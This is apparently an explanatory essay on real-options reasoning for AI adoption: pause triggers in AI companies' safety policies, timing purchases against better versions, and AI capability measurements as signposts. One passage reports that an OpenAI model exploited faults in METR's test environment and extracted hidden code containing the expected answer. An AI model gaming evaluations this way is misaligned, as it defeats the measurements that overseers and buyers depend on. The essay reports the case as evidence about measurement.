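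Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had made an important commitment to pause training if its models' capabilities outgrew its ability to control them. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that Anthropic rolled back this commitment in February 2026, when it revised its Responsible Scaling Policy. The company was concerned about what would happen if one developer paused while others carried on. This concern about competition is serious, but the change removed the most definite action in the policy before anyone had to take it.

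### What makes a trigger binding

A trigger, like any right to stop, has value only if the managers act on it. In the AI example, stopping after a bad result is worth 22.05. The staged value falls from 30.5 towards 8.45 as the probability that the managers ignore such a result rises. If that probability exceeds about 45%, the organisation would do better to skip the pilot and commit today.

Managers are most likely to ignore a trigger when acting on it is expensive and the evidence is debatable. One remedy is to make stopping the default, as the 30-minute rule does. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, extends this idea to whole training runs. It recommends requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run that uses reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for results. Under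 that rule, a run would stop unless someone made the case for continuing it. But OpenAI describes full safety cases, with the rigour expected in aviation or nuclear power, as an aspiration.

Outside measurement helps too, because a company that gains from a release has a reason to read uncertain results favourably. In November, OpenAI signed agreements for Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire to examine its models and safeguards from inside the company. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that they may see unreleased models, training data and monitoring systems, depending on the work. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that the terms fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged in September. Apollo may publish unfavourable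 findings, though OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, including some of the evidence. The assessors can make it harder to hide a crossed threshold, but their role as described is to investigate and report, so OpenAI still has to decide what to do about their findings.

Law can give companies more reason to act on a trigger. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices meet Californian and European requirements. It noted that some of its internal practices go beyond those requirements, and these depend on the company's willingness to keep them. California sued OpenAI in November, and its attorney general, Rob Bonta, described the Hugging Face break-in as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". A court can punish a company afterwards and so give others a reason to act sooner, but a court case comes too late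 to serve as the trigger.

Finally, a company that can rewrite its own triggers can avoid acting on them. Anthropic revised its own pledge, and AINews' *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race* reports that since 2025 OpenAI has allowed itself to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Companies do need some freedom to revise, since thresholds written in 2023 may measure the wrong things by 2026. The Environment Agency was right to change its dates when it learned that the works would take longer, but its revision made it act earlier, whereas Anthropic's removed an obligation to act. A policy could let stricter requirements take effect at once, but subject weaker ones to outside review and a waiting period at least as long as the lead time of the safeguards they affect. This would prevent a company from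 relaxing a threshold in the same week that a model reached it.

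## Waiting for a better version when its date is disputed

Even when a project is worth starting, buyers of a fast-improving technology often hesitate because a better version is coming. An organisation that signs a long contract for today's AI system may regret it if the developer releases a much stronger one next spring, but an organisation that waits for the stronger system may wait ten years.

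Balcer and Lippman (1984), in *Technological expectations and adoption of improved technology*, studied a firm that knows what the best technology on sale is worth but not when a better one will appear. As a result, the announcement of a new discovery can delay the adoption of technology already on the market, as Hoppe (2002) notes in *The Timing of New Technology Adoption*, a survey of such models.

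### The longest delay worth accepting

Suppose an organisation would make a net gain of 20 million by adopting today's version of an AI system, but could then never adopt the better version, which would bring a net gain of 50 million. The discount rate is 10% a year, compounded continuously. All the figures are invented.

The simplest assumption about the date is a constant arrival rate, a, which is the chance per year that the better version appears if it hasn't appeared yet. The mean delay is then 1/a, so a rate of 0.5 means an average wait of two years. The probability that the version is still missing after t years is e^(−at), and a gain of 50 at that point is worth 50e^(−0.1t) today. Averaging over all the possible dates, waiting is worth

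50 × a/(a + 0.1).

This exceeds 20 if a is greater than 1/15. The organisation should therefore wait if the mean delay is under 15 years.

If the developer instead promised an exact date, the organisation should wait only if that date were less than about 9.2 years away. It can accept a longer average delay when the date is uncertain because the version might arrive early, which would be worth a great deal.

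### Why averaging the dates goes wrong

Now suppose the organisation's planners disagree. Half of them expect rapid progress and a mean delay of 2 years, which makes waiting worth 41.7. The other half expect slow progress and a mean delay of 30 years, which makes waiting worth 12.5. The organisation gives the two views equal weight, but it might combine them in several ways.

| What the organisation averages | Result | Value of waiting | Advice |
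|---|---|---|---|
| The two values of waiting | – | 27.1 | Wait |
| The two mean delays | 16 years | 19.2 | Adopt today |
| The two arrival rates | 0.267 a year | 36.4 | Wait |

Only the first row is correct. Averaging the delays replaces the two scenarios with a third that nobody believes in. It also undervalues waiting, because the value of waiting falls steeply over the first few years of delay and slowly after that. Compared with the mean delay of 16 years, a delay 14 years shorter adds 22.4 to the value, while one 14 years longer removes only 6.7. The average of the values therefore exceeds the value at the average delay, an example of Jensen's inequality.

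Averaging the arrival rates is the opposite mistake. The average of 0.267 is correct at the start, but the calculation holds it constant, even though a long wait without an arrival would be a strong sign that progress is slow.

Forecasters usually publish medians, which can mislead in a similar way. With equal weights on the two scenarios, the median delay until the version arrives is about 4.1 years, but the mean is 16 years. Someone who used the median as the mean delay in the formula would value waiting at about 35 instead of 27.1.

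### What time without an arrival teaches

The figure of 27.1 applies if the organisation waits however long the better version takes. The organisation can do better by giving up at some point and adopting the version it passed over.

With equal initial weights, the odds in favour of the fast scenario after t years without an arrival are

e^(−0.5t) / e^(−t/30) = e^(−0.467t).

Let h be the current arrival rate, averaged over the two scenarios with the updated weights. If the organisation waits a little longer, it puts off a gain of 20, which costs 0.1 × 20 = 2 per year of delay. In return, it has a chance h per year of getting 50 instead of 20, which is worth 30h. It should stop waiting when the two are equal:

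30h = 2, so h = 1/15.

| Years without an arrival | Weight on the fast scenario | Current arrival rate | Benefit of waiting, per year | Cost of waiting, per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.267 | 8.0 | 2 |
| 1 | 39% | 0.213 | 6.4 | 2 |
| 2 | 28% | 0.165 | 5.0 | 2 |
| 4 | 13% | 0.096 | 2.9 | 2 |
| 5.5 | 7% | 0.067 | 2.0 | 2 |

The arrival rate reaches 1/15 when the weight on the fast scenario drops to 1/14. The odds are then 1 to 13, and solving e^(−0.467t) = 1/13 gives t = 5.5 years. Because the rate can only fall further, the organisation has no reason to wait beyond that date.

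Waiting up to 5.5 years for the better version, and adopting today's version if it hasn't arrived by then, is worth about 40.9 in the fast scenario and 16.1 in the slow one, or 28.5 on average. The better version has about a 55% chance of arriving in time. If the planners could find out immediately which scenario was true, the expected value would be 30.8.

The deadline depends only moderately on the initial weights. A planner who starts with a weight of 20% on the fast scenario should give up waiting after about 2.5 years, and one who starts with 80% should give up after about 8.5 years. Both should therefore wait today, even though they disagree strongly about how likely the fast scenario is.

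Balcer and Lippman found the same pattern in a model with many innovations. As time passes without a new advance, the firm in their model revises its expectations, and it may eventually buy a technology it was earlier right to refuse. This can't happen in the simplest models, where the arrival rate is known and constant, so a reason to wait this year is equally good next year.

The rule also assumes that the arrival rate falls with time. It may instead rise, for example when a developer has announced that the model it is training will take several years to finish. Suppose nothing can arrive for three years and the arrival rate is 0.5 thereafter. The current rate is zero, well below 1/15, yet waiting is worth 30.9 because the organisation expects the rate to jump. *Optimal technology adoption when the arrival rate of new technologies changes* (2015) finds that, for a fixed average time between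 arrivals, greater variability in that time can hasten investment if the rate is due to rise and delay it if the rate is due to drop. A planner therefore needs to know the shape of a forecast as well as its midpoint.

The absence of a better version is evidence of slow progress only if someone has been trying to produce it. Décamps, Gensbittel and Mariotti (2021), in *Investment Timing and Technological Breakthrough*, model developers who produce a better technology once market conditions are good enough to cover their costs, and a buyer who doesn't know how good they must be. If conditions reach a new high and nothing appears, the buyer learns that the developers need a still better market. If conditions then worsen, the buyer learns nothing more by waiting, and after a large enough fall it buys the existing technology. They predict that firms will buy new technologies in booms and established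 ones in slumps.

The same argument applies to other causes of delay. OpenAI's training pauses in 2026 delayed its work for safety reasons. A buyer who counted those weeks as ordinary waiting time would become too pessimistic about how fast the technology can improve.

### A stream of improvements

Usually more than one better version is on the way. Farzin, Huisman and Kort (1998), in *Optimal Timing of Technology Adoption*, modelled a firm that can't reverse its choice and faces a series of improvements without knowing when each will arrive or how large it will be. According to Hoppe, the firm should adopt as soon as the best technology on sale is worth more than a certain threshold. On this account, the threshold is higher than under the ordinary NPV rule if the firm can adopt only once. Ulrich Doraszelski later corrected the original article by showing that the threshold is also higher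 than under the NPV rule when the firm can switch a limited number of times.

A simplified example shows where the threshold comes from. Suppose each new version adds 5 to the organisation's net gain and one arrives every two years on average, so the expected improvement is 2.5 a year. If the current version offers a net gain of 20, delay costs 2 a year, and the organisation should wait for the next version. At a net gain of 25, delay costs 2.5 a year, and the organisation should adopt even though it knows better versions will follow. Under the ordinary NPV rule, it would adopt any version with a positive net gain.

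This threshold exists because each improvement adds the same amount of value. If each improvement instead raised the value of the best version by a percentage, and that value grew faster on average than the discount rate, a buyer who could adopt only once would wait forever. Real buyers don't, partly because few technologies improve that quickly for long and partly because most buyers can adopt more than once.

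There is some evidence that buyers wait for improvements. Hoppe describes the basic oxygen furnace, a major advance in steelmaking from 1949. The first large American steel producer adopted it in 1964, and by 1968 it accounted for only 12.2% of the country's steel capacity. The share reached 80% by 1980. Doraszelski argues that firms may have been waiting for the furnace to become sufficiently advanced. Reluctance to scrap older furnaces that still worked could produce the same delay, so the dates alone don't establish that firms were waiting for improvements. Weiss (1994), in *The Effects of Expectations on Technology Adoption*, tested the idea more directly and found evidence that expected improvements influence buyers.

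### Adopting now and upgrading later

In *Investment in technological innovations*, Grenadier and Weiss (1997) model a firm that can buy both the current version of a technology and the next one. The next version's arrival date and profitability are uncertain, and what a firm learns by adopting early helps it benefit from later innovations. The model yields four strategies.

| Strategy | Current version | When the next version arrives |
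|---|---|---|
| Compulsive | Buy it | Upgrade |
| Buy-and-hold | Buy it | Keep the old version |
| Leapfrog | Skip it | Buy the new version |
| Laggard | Skip it | Buy the old version |

A laggard can be rational to put off adopting the old version, because waiting keeps open the chance of something better, and it can still fall back on the old version if the new one disappoints.

In the AI example so far, the organisation had to choose between buy-and-hold and leapfrog. Suppose instead that it can adopt today for a net gain of 20 and upgrade when the better version arrives, for a further net gain of u. Waiting now has a smaller advantage. When the better version comes, an organisation that waited is ahead by 50 − 20 − u, so it should stop waiting when

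h × (30 − u) = 2.

| Extra gain from upgrading, u | Value of adopting today | Best time to give up waiting | Value of the best plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.0 | 5.5 years | 28.5 |
| 10 | 25.4 | 3.8 years | 29.4 |
| 15 | 28.1 | 2.8 years | 30.1 |
| 22.5 | 32.2 | Adopt today | 32.2 |

If upgrading adds at least 22.5, the organisation should adopt now. If it adds 30, an early adopter gets the same total of 50 as an organisation that waited, but receives 20 of it sooner. The learning in Grenadier and Weiss's model favours adopting early, because staff who have used one version may get more out of the next.

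The table also shows what a contract clause guaranteeing an upgrade with a gain of 15 is worth. An organisation determined to adopt today should pay up to 8.1 for the clause, which raises its expected gain from 20 to 28.1. An organisation willing to wait should pay no more than 1.6, because waiting already gives it access to the better version. With hosted AI systems, changing versions may require little more than a new setting and a round of tests, but a buyer that has installed specialised computers or retrained thousands of staff around one product has a much smaller u.

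*Effects of ambiguity on innovation strategies* extends Grenadier and Weiss's model and finds that leapfrog and laggard strategies dominate when innovation is rapid, while compulsive and buy-and-hold strategies dominate when it is slow. The AI example shows the same pattern. With u at 15, leapfrogging is worth 41.7 in the fast scenario and adopting today is worth 32.5. In the slow scenario, leapfrogging is worth 12.5 and adopting today is worth 23.75. Managers who distrust their own estimate of the arrival date, and dislike that uncertainty, are less willing to rule out any of the four strategies.

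### The developer's decision

The date of the next version also depends on when its developer chooses to release it. In *Breakthroughs, Backlashes and Artificial General Intelligence*, Gries and Naudé (2022) apply real options theory to a developer pursuing artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they treat as a potential superintelligence. The developer spends a constant amount on research each year. At any time it can launch what it has, continue research, or conclude that the project will never pay.

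The profit available from a launch jumps up after a breakthrough and down after a backlash. Gries and Naudé's examples of backlashes are the British government's Lighthill report of 1973, after which investment in AI collapsed, and the failure of hundreds of AI firms after expert systems proved too expensive in the late 1980s. Their main example of a breakthrough is the 2006 work on deep learning that began the current boom.

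The developer should launch when its potential annual profit reaches

Y* = β/(β − 1) × k × I(T).

Here I(T) is everything the developer has spent on research by year T, including interest. The factor k converts that sum into an annual profit, allowing for good and bad surprises after the launch. The multiplier β/(β − 1) has the same form as McDonald and Siegel's.

Including I(T) is a weakness in the model, because money already spent shouldn't affect the decision to launch. In this formula, a developer that has wasted more money needs a higher profit before it will release the same product.

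The treatment of jumps is more useful. Suppose a developer needs its potential profit to rise by 20, and one major event occurs every two years on average. Breakthroughs add 10 on average, backlashes remove 10 on average, and 60% of events are breakthroughs. Potential profit then rises by an expected 1 a year. The expected wait is 30 years, not 20, because the breakthrough that takes profit past the required level overshoots it by 10 on average. If 55% of events are breakthroughs, the expected wait doubles to 60 years. At 50%, it is infinite. People who agree about how often major events happen can give very different dates because they disagree slightly about what share will be backlashes.

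Gries and Naudé find that more frequent events bring the launch forward only under certain conditions, one of which is that breakthroughs sufficiently outweigh backlashes. They also find that a developer that expects mostly good surprises after launch may release an early prototype even if it is imperfect and possibly unsafe.

They conclude that AGI will take too much time and money for most private entrepreneurs, and that a government or a very large company such as Google or Alibaba is more likely to build it. The model alone can't support that conclusion, because they never estimate its parameters. A small firm can also raise money from investors who can bear the risk, as OpenAI and Anthropic did.

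### What AI forecasters expect

The AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI progress, estimates when a milestone it calls the Automated Coder will arrive. A company developing AGI reaches this point when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median for the milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland's forecast by a similar amount. The group had published its forecasting model only three months earlier.

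The AI Futures Project's next update changed the forecast less. It reported slightly shorter timelines and somewhat more confidence in them, because the project had improved both its model and its evidence. The original model relies heavily on measurements by METR, a research organisation, of how long a coding task AI systems can complete, based on the time the task takes a skilled person. If those measurements are a poor guide to work inside an AI company, the forecast may be wrong even if the measured trend continues.

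Another year of data won't necessarily narrow the range. Replying to a reader, the AI Futures Project wrote that uncertainty should fall on average, but might grow if progress turned out to be slower than expected, because the remaining probability would be spread over more years and growth in computing power and research staff is likely to slow later. The same thing happens in the AI example. After 5.5 years without an arrival, the organisation is much surer that progress is slow, yet the average remaining delay has risen from 16 years to 28.

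Forecasts also differ because people are predicting dates for different milestones. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* reported views close to Lifland's on two milestones, but gave an earlier date for the Automated Coder and a later one for AI that outperforms top experts across nearly all intellectual work. Calling this person simply more optimistic or more pessimistic than Lifland about the speed of AI progress would be misleading. The commenter had first reported a different position, corrected it after checking the numbers, and said the views weren't very stable. Planners therefore have reason to be careful about treating a forecaster's median as a settled belief.

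These milestones differ from the better version that the organisation is waiting for. An AI company might replace its programmers years before a hospital could get a system that was reliable enough, legally approved and compatible with its records. Or the hospital might need only a modest improvement that no forecaster tracks.

The expected size of the improvement can matter more than its date. In the table below, adopting today's version still gives 20, and the organisation still can't upgrade.

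| Net gain from the better version | Longest mean delay worth accepting |
|---|---|
| 25 | 2.5 years |
| 30 | 5 years |
| 50 | 15 years |
| 100 | 40 years |

Two planners who expect mean delays of 3 and 12 years should both wait if they agree that the better version is worth 50. Two planners who both expect a mean delay of 10 years should make opposite choices if one thinks the better version is worth 50 and the other thinks it is worth 30. Measured from the spring of 2026, Kokotajlo's revision shortened his median wait from nearly four years to a little over two. That revision would probably not affect the organisation's decision if the improvement is worth 50, but it could if the improvement is worth 25.

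Planners can start working out now what would count as a better version, even though the dispute over its date will be settled only gradually, as time passes. They can list the tasks the version must perform, the error rate they would accept and the cost of installing it, and then estimate the gain. The list also lets them tell whether the version has arrived. Without one, supporters of waiting could say after every disappointing release that the real improvement is still to come, and the organisation could pass its 5.5-year deadline without noticing.

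## Learning which scenario is unfolding

The 5.5-year deadline came from updating two scenario weights as time passed without a better version appearing. Planners can also update the weights using other evidence, such as pilot results or a published measurement. The earlier staged value of 30.5 was based on the assumption that the pilot would always identify the correct scenario.

### An imperfect pilot

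Suppose the pilot can only come back "good" or "bad". The planners think it will come back good with probability 0.8 if progress is fast, 0.5 if it is steady and 0.2 if it stalls. These probabilities are likelihoods, meaning the chance of seeing the evidence if a given scenario is true. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities, combines them with the initial weights:

new weight = (old weight × likelihood) / (sum of old weight × likelihood over all scenarios).

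For a good result, the three products are 0.28, 0.15 and 0.07. Their sum, 0.5, is the overall chance of a good result, and dividing each product by this sum gives the new weights.

| Scenario | Initial weight | Weight after a good result | Weight after a bad result | Gain from committing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast progress | 0.35 | 0.56 | 0.14 | 120 |
| Steady progress | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 10 |
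| Stalled progress | 0.35 | 0.14 | 0.56 | −70 |

Committing after a good result is worth 60.4 on average. After a bad result it would lose 19.4, so the organisation stops. The staged value is

0.9 × 0.5 × 60.4 − 10 = 17.2.

Committing today is worth 20.5, so the organisation should skip this pilot. The main problem with the pilot is that one time in five it leads the organisation to abandon a project worth 120, and one time in five to go ahead with a project that loses 70. Even without the delay, the pilot would be worth only 0.5 × 60.4 − 10 = 20.2. The organisation should pay at most 6.7 for it, compared with 20 for a perfect pilot.

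To find out how accurate the pilot has to be, replace 0.8 with q and 0.2 with 1 − q. The staged value becomes

0.9 × [0.35q × 120 + 0.30 × 0.5 × 10 − 0.35(1 − q) × 70] − 10 = 59.85q − 30.7,

which exceeds 20.5 only if q is above about 0.86. If q is below about 0.65, the organisation would commit even after a bad result. The pilot would then change nothing, and the staged value would be the 8.45 calculated earlier for a pilot that never affects the decision.

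Running the pilot in three departments and following the majority result can improve accuracy. If each department's result has the original likelihoods and the total cost is still 10, the majority is right about 90% of the time in the fast and stalled scenarios, and the staged value rises to 22.9. These figures assume that the departments' errors are independent. If all three use the same badly written instructions, they may all fail for that reason, and the organisation would learn little more than it would from one department.

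A good result multiplies the odds of fast against stalled progress by 0.8/0.2 = 4 for every planner who accepts the likelihoods, whatever their initial weights. A planner who started at 1 to 4 moves to even odds, and one who started at 4 to 1 moves to 16 to 1. Planners should agree on the likelihoods before the pilot starts, because afterwards a sceptic can attribute a good result to enthusiastic volunteers and an optimist can blame a bad one on poor training.

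### Closing a coal plant under six scenarios

*Green investment and asset stranding under transition scenario uncertainty* (Flora and Tankov, 2023) builds this kind of learning into a full real options model. The owner of a German coal-fired power station with 30 years of life left can close it in any year, but doesn't know which of six climate scenarios is unfolding. The scenarios come from the Network for Greening the Financial System, a group of central banks and financial supervisors, and range from no new climate policy to net-zero carbon dioxide emissions worldwide by 2050.

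Each year the owner observes a signal, Germany's greenhouse gas emissions from energy production, and multiplies the weight of each scenario by

exp(−(y − μ)²/(2σ²)).

Here y is the observed emissions, μ is the level the scenario predicts for that year, and σ is the typical size of random deviations. The owner then rescales the weights to add up to 1. Flora and Tankov estimated σ at about 109 million tonnes from almost 50 years of data. With that much noise, if a year's emissions fall exactly on one scenario's path, the odds of that scenario against one whose path is 100 million tonnes away rise by a factor of only about 1.5. If the paths are 300 million tonnes apart, the factor is about 45.

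The owner then uses the current weights to decide whether to close the plant. Closure is the better choice if the value of continuing falls below the payoff from closure, which Flora and Tankov set at zero. They estimated the value of continuing, given the weights and the random movements in electricity, coal and carbon prices, by working backwards through 200,000 simulated histories with Longstaff and Schwartz's regression method. The next table gives the plant's value when the owner knows the scenario from the start.

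| Scenario | Value if the plant must run for 30 years (€ million) | Value with the right to close (€ million) | Best year to close |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current policies | 2,777 | 2,777 | 30 |
| National pledges carried out | −1,191 | 254 | 9 |
| Warming kept below 2°C | −1,942 | 426 | 11 |
| Delayed transition | −28,319 | 992 | 11 |
| Net zero by 2050 | −26,937 | −15 | 1 |
| Net zero, uneven across sectors | −40,080 | −315 | 1 |

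If the six scenarios were equally likely, the right to close would turn an average loss of about €16 billion into a gain of about €690 million. Part of that loss is artificial, because the model's plant keeps generating no matter how high the carbon price rises, whereas a real operator would cut production.

When the owner has to infer the scenario from emissions, the plant is worth 25% less than when the owner knows it. Noise in the emissions signal always lowers the plant's value, but it can make the owner close either earlier or later. With only the current-policies and net-zero scenarios in the model, a noisier signal makes the owner close later on average, because an owner in the net-zero scenario takes longer to recognise it. With all six scenarios, the owner closes earlier on average, because in the two middle scenarios the owner often mistakes the early years for a much stricter policy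 and closes a plant that could have run profitably for another decade.

Under the delayed transition, emissions follow the current-policies path until 2030, so no observation before then can separate the two scenarios. This costs the owner nothing, because the plant should keep running until then in both. Confusing the national pledges with net zero is expensive, because the plant should close after nine years under the pledges but immediately under net zero. Planners should therefore look for signposts that separate scenarios requiring different actions, and can ignore distinctions that don't affect the next decision.

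Flora and Tankov's other example is an investor who may build a coal plant that captures its carbon emissions. Building is never worthwhile under current policies, but in the other five scenarios the investor should build within about six years. Having to learn the scenario from emissions reduces the option's value by only 7%, probably because building soon is right in most scenarios.

Flora and Tankov conclude that scenario uncertainty can delay green investment considerably, but their results show this only when the signal is moderately noisy. When it is very noisy, the average investment date moves earlier again because investors learn little by waiting. The probability of building also rises, because some investors build without realising they are in the current-policies scenario. More volatile electricity and coal prices raise the value of both options, whereas poor information about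 which outcome is coming lowers it. The earlier rule that uncertainty makes an option more valuable therefore applies only to uncertainty about the range of possible outcomes.

The 25% figure may be too high, because the owner in the model learns only from emissions and ignores what the carbon price reveals about the scenario. But it may also be too low, because the model assumes that one of the six scenarios is true. An owner facing a future outside the list would still become increasingly confident in whichever scenario came closest.

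### How long two growth rates take to separate

The organisation's planners disagreed earlier about whether an indicator of AI capability doubles every 4 months or every 7. The two rates imply 3 and about 1.71 doublings a year, a gap of 1.29. Suppose yearly growth also varies at random around its average, with a standard deviation of σ doublings. Starting from even odds, the average time until the evidence favours the true rate by 19 to 1 is

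2σ² × ln(19) / 1.29².

This is about 3.6 years if σ is one doubling and about 0.9 years if σ is half a doubling. Both noise levels are illustrative. Halving the noise cuts the time to a quarter, and halving the gap between the rates quadruples it. Telling a 4-month doubling time from a 5-month one would take about 16 years at the higher noise level and about 4 at the lower.

The safeguards in the earlier example took 12 months to build. With noise of one doubling a year, the organisation would usually have to start building them long before it knew which rate was right.

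METR's coding measurements, which the AI Futures Project uses in its forecasts, give some idea of how noisy such an indicator is. METR estimated that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model, could complete tasks that take a person 162 minutes, with a range from 75 to 350 minutes. If that range covers 95% of the probability, the standard deviation is a little over half a doubling. This is measurement error, whereas the formula above concerns variation in progress itself. Measurement error matters less as time passes, because the two growth paths move further apart while the error stays the same size. If it were the only noise, two readings about a year and a half apart would be enough to reach odds of 19 to 1.

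The formula also assumes that the rate stays constant. METR examined Anthropic's internal data between August and October 2026. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), it found that the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, measured on Anthropic's own index of test results (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). If progress sped up by that factor, a 7-month doubling time would fall to about 3.7 months. Planners who had spent years collecting evidence for the slower rate would then be most confident in it when it stopped holding.

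METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in Anthropic's own research, but called that figure very uncertain. It also cautioned that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent rate look more exceptional than it is. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful. Planners can add a scenario in which progress speeds up partway through, but each added scenario increases the time needed to tell from the evidence which one is unfolding.

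### Learning by waiting and learning by deploying

In the coal example, the owner learns about climate policy at no extra cost, and would learn just as much after closing the plant. Fisher and Hanemann called this independent learning, as opposed to dependent learning, which comes only from going ahead. The organisation's best plan depends on which kind of learning it can expect. The next table is based on the original weights and the assumption that the information, once it comes, is perfect.

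| Plan | Value if a year of waiting reveals the scenario | Value if only a pilot reveals it |
|---|---|---|
| Commit today | 20.5 | 20.5 |
| Wait a year, then commit or stop | 40.5 | 18.5 |
| Run the pilot today | 30.5 | 30.5 |
| Wait a year, then run the pilot | 27.5 | 27.5 |

If the information will arrive with or without a pilot, the organisation should wait, since a pilot would cost 10 and provide no extra information. If the information comes only from use, the organisation would learn nothing by waiting a year, so it should start the pilot now.

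Learning from use can justify a small start even when the full project looks bad. A sceptic might put weights of 0.20, 0.30 and 0.50 on fast, steady and stalled progress. Committing today would then lose 8 on average, but a perfect pilot would be worth 14.3 and the imperfect pilot 2.3. The organisation rejected the imperfect pilot under the original weights because committing at once was better, but the sceptic's best alternative is to do nothing and gain nothing.

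The example so far has ignored the limits of what a pilot can reveal. A pilot shows how well the organisation's own staff work with today's system, but little about how quickly the next version will improve. The planners should therefore doubt a likelihood as high as 0.8 for a pilot meant to reveal the pace of progress. They can follow that pace through measurements other people publish, and keep the pilot small and focused on questions that only their own staff can answer.

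OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives examples of what an organisation can learn about AI agents only by using them. The company estimates that its coding agents succeeded on their own in 79% of tasks involving monitoring training runs, but in only 35% of those involving launching the runs and 25% of those involving writing code to serve its models. An organisation that knew only an average score could easily deploy the agents on the wrong work.

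### AI measurements as signposts

The best-known published signpost is METR's time horizon, explained in its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR pays skilled professionals to complete software tasks and records how long they take. It then fits a curve that predicts an AI system's chance of success from the human completion time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the predicted chance of success is 50%. A two-hour horizon doesn't mean that the system works for two hours or can do everything a person does in two hours.

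The estimated doubling time depends partly on the choice of tasks. In January, METR (2026) enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228, and its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, even though the AI systems had not changed. That is a drop from about 5.4 months to 4.3, which is a good part of the difference between the planners' two scenarios.

Some doublings of the time horizon are also easier than others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed the 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI systems as tasks taking 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Planners could mistake quick progress through the easy range for a faster underlying rate.

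A more serious problem is that the suite has too few long tasks to measure the best systems reliably. Only 31 of its 228 tasks take a person 8 hours or more, and METR regards measurements above 16 hours as unreliable. If a system's true horizon is 16 hours today, a year later it would be 128 hours with a 4-month doubling time and about 52 hours with a 7-month one. In both cases, the suite could show only that the horizon was above 16 hours. That result is nearly as likely under one scenario as under the other, so planners who see it should keep their scenario weights unchanged.

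In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found that the result depended mostly on how METR scored cheating. The model exploited faults in the test environment more often than any other public model METR had tested in the same setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
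| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

The highest and lowest estimates are more than 4.5 doublings apart, or about 18 months of progress at the 4-month rate and 32 months at the 7-month rate. METR considered none of the three estimates robust. It concluded that the model was not far beyond its rivals, based partly on other test scores and partly on the long-term trend. That is a reasonable way to judge one model, but planners can't use the judgement as new evidence about the trend.

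METR updated its tests in November. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that AI capabilities are improving rapidly and that the improvement is getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Gains continued on tasks that a computer can check, but METR's staff found that none of the evaluations AI systems designed for them were useful. An organisation whose work depends on judgement should give the coding trend less weight.

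The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single scale, the *Epoch Capabilities Index*, to avoid relying on one suite. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November, above what the trend before GPT-6 Astra would have predicted. This is some evidence for faster progress, but it is only one model, and points on the index don't translate directly into the value of a deployment. Flaws in the underlying benchmarks also affect the index. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that when Epoch AI reviewed eight benchmarks in October, it verified one, rated three flawed and lacked enough information to judge the other four.

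Growth in computing power has no such ceiling. Bogaart and colleagues estimate that new AI computing capacity doubles every nine months. But METR was confident that faster growth in computing had not caused the acceleration at Anthropic, so planners watching only chips and data centres would have missed it.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has faced similar limits. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* cites the institute's estimate that Astra can solve, without writing out any reasoning, mathematical problems that take a person about 30 minutes. The paper also gives a range of 8 minutes to 1 hour on a broader suite, which Astra had nearly exhausted. Even the bottom of that range is above 7 minutes, which the same forecasters' median prediction did not reach until 2028. A result can therefore be too imprecise to give a growth rate and still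 be strong evidence against a slow scenario.

Performance on real work is another check. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmark trends greatly overstate what AI systems can do inside companies, and that the gap is widening. OpenAI's figures partly support this. Between March and October, its agents' estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that take four to eight hours.

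Fitting METR's type of curve through the middle of each range gives a rough 50% horizon of 51 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October, which implies a doubling time of about 5 months. But the 80% horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 16, which implies a doubling time of about 19 months. These are crude estimates from two points per curve, and the 80% figures lie far outside the data. The mix of tasks may also have changed as researchers gave better agents harder work. Still, planners who need 80% reliability could reasonably see slow progress in the same data where others see fast progress. They should decide what reliability their deployment requires before they choose the signpost.

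### Whether evidence would end the disagreement

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, a Forecasting Research Institute study by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, examined whether 22 people with very different views on AI could find evidence that would bring their views closer. The concerned group, all experts in relevant fields, put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%. The sceptical group, mostly forecasters with strong records on other questions, put it at 0.12%. The two groups worked together to find cruxes, the questions whose answers, due by 2030, would change their beliefs the most.

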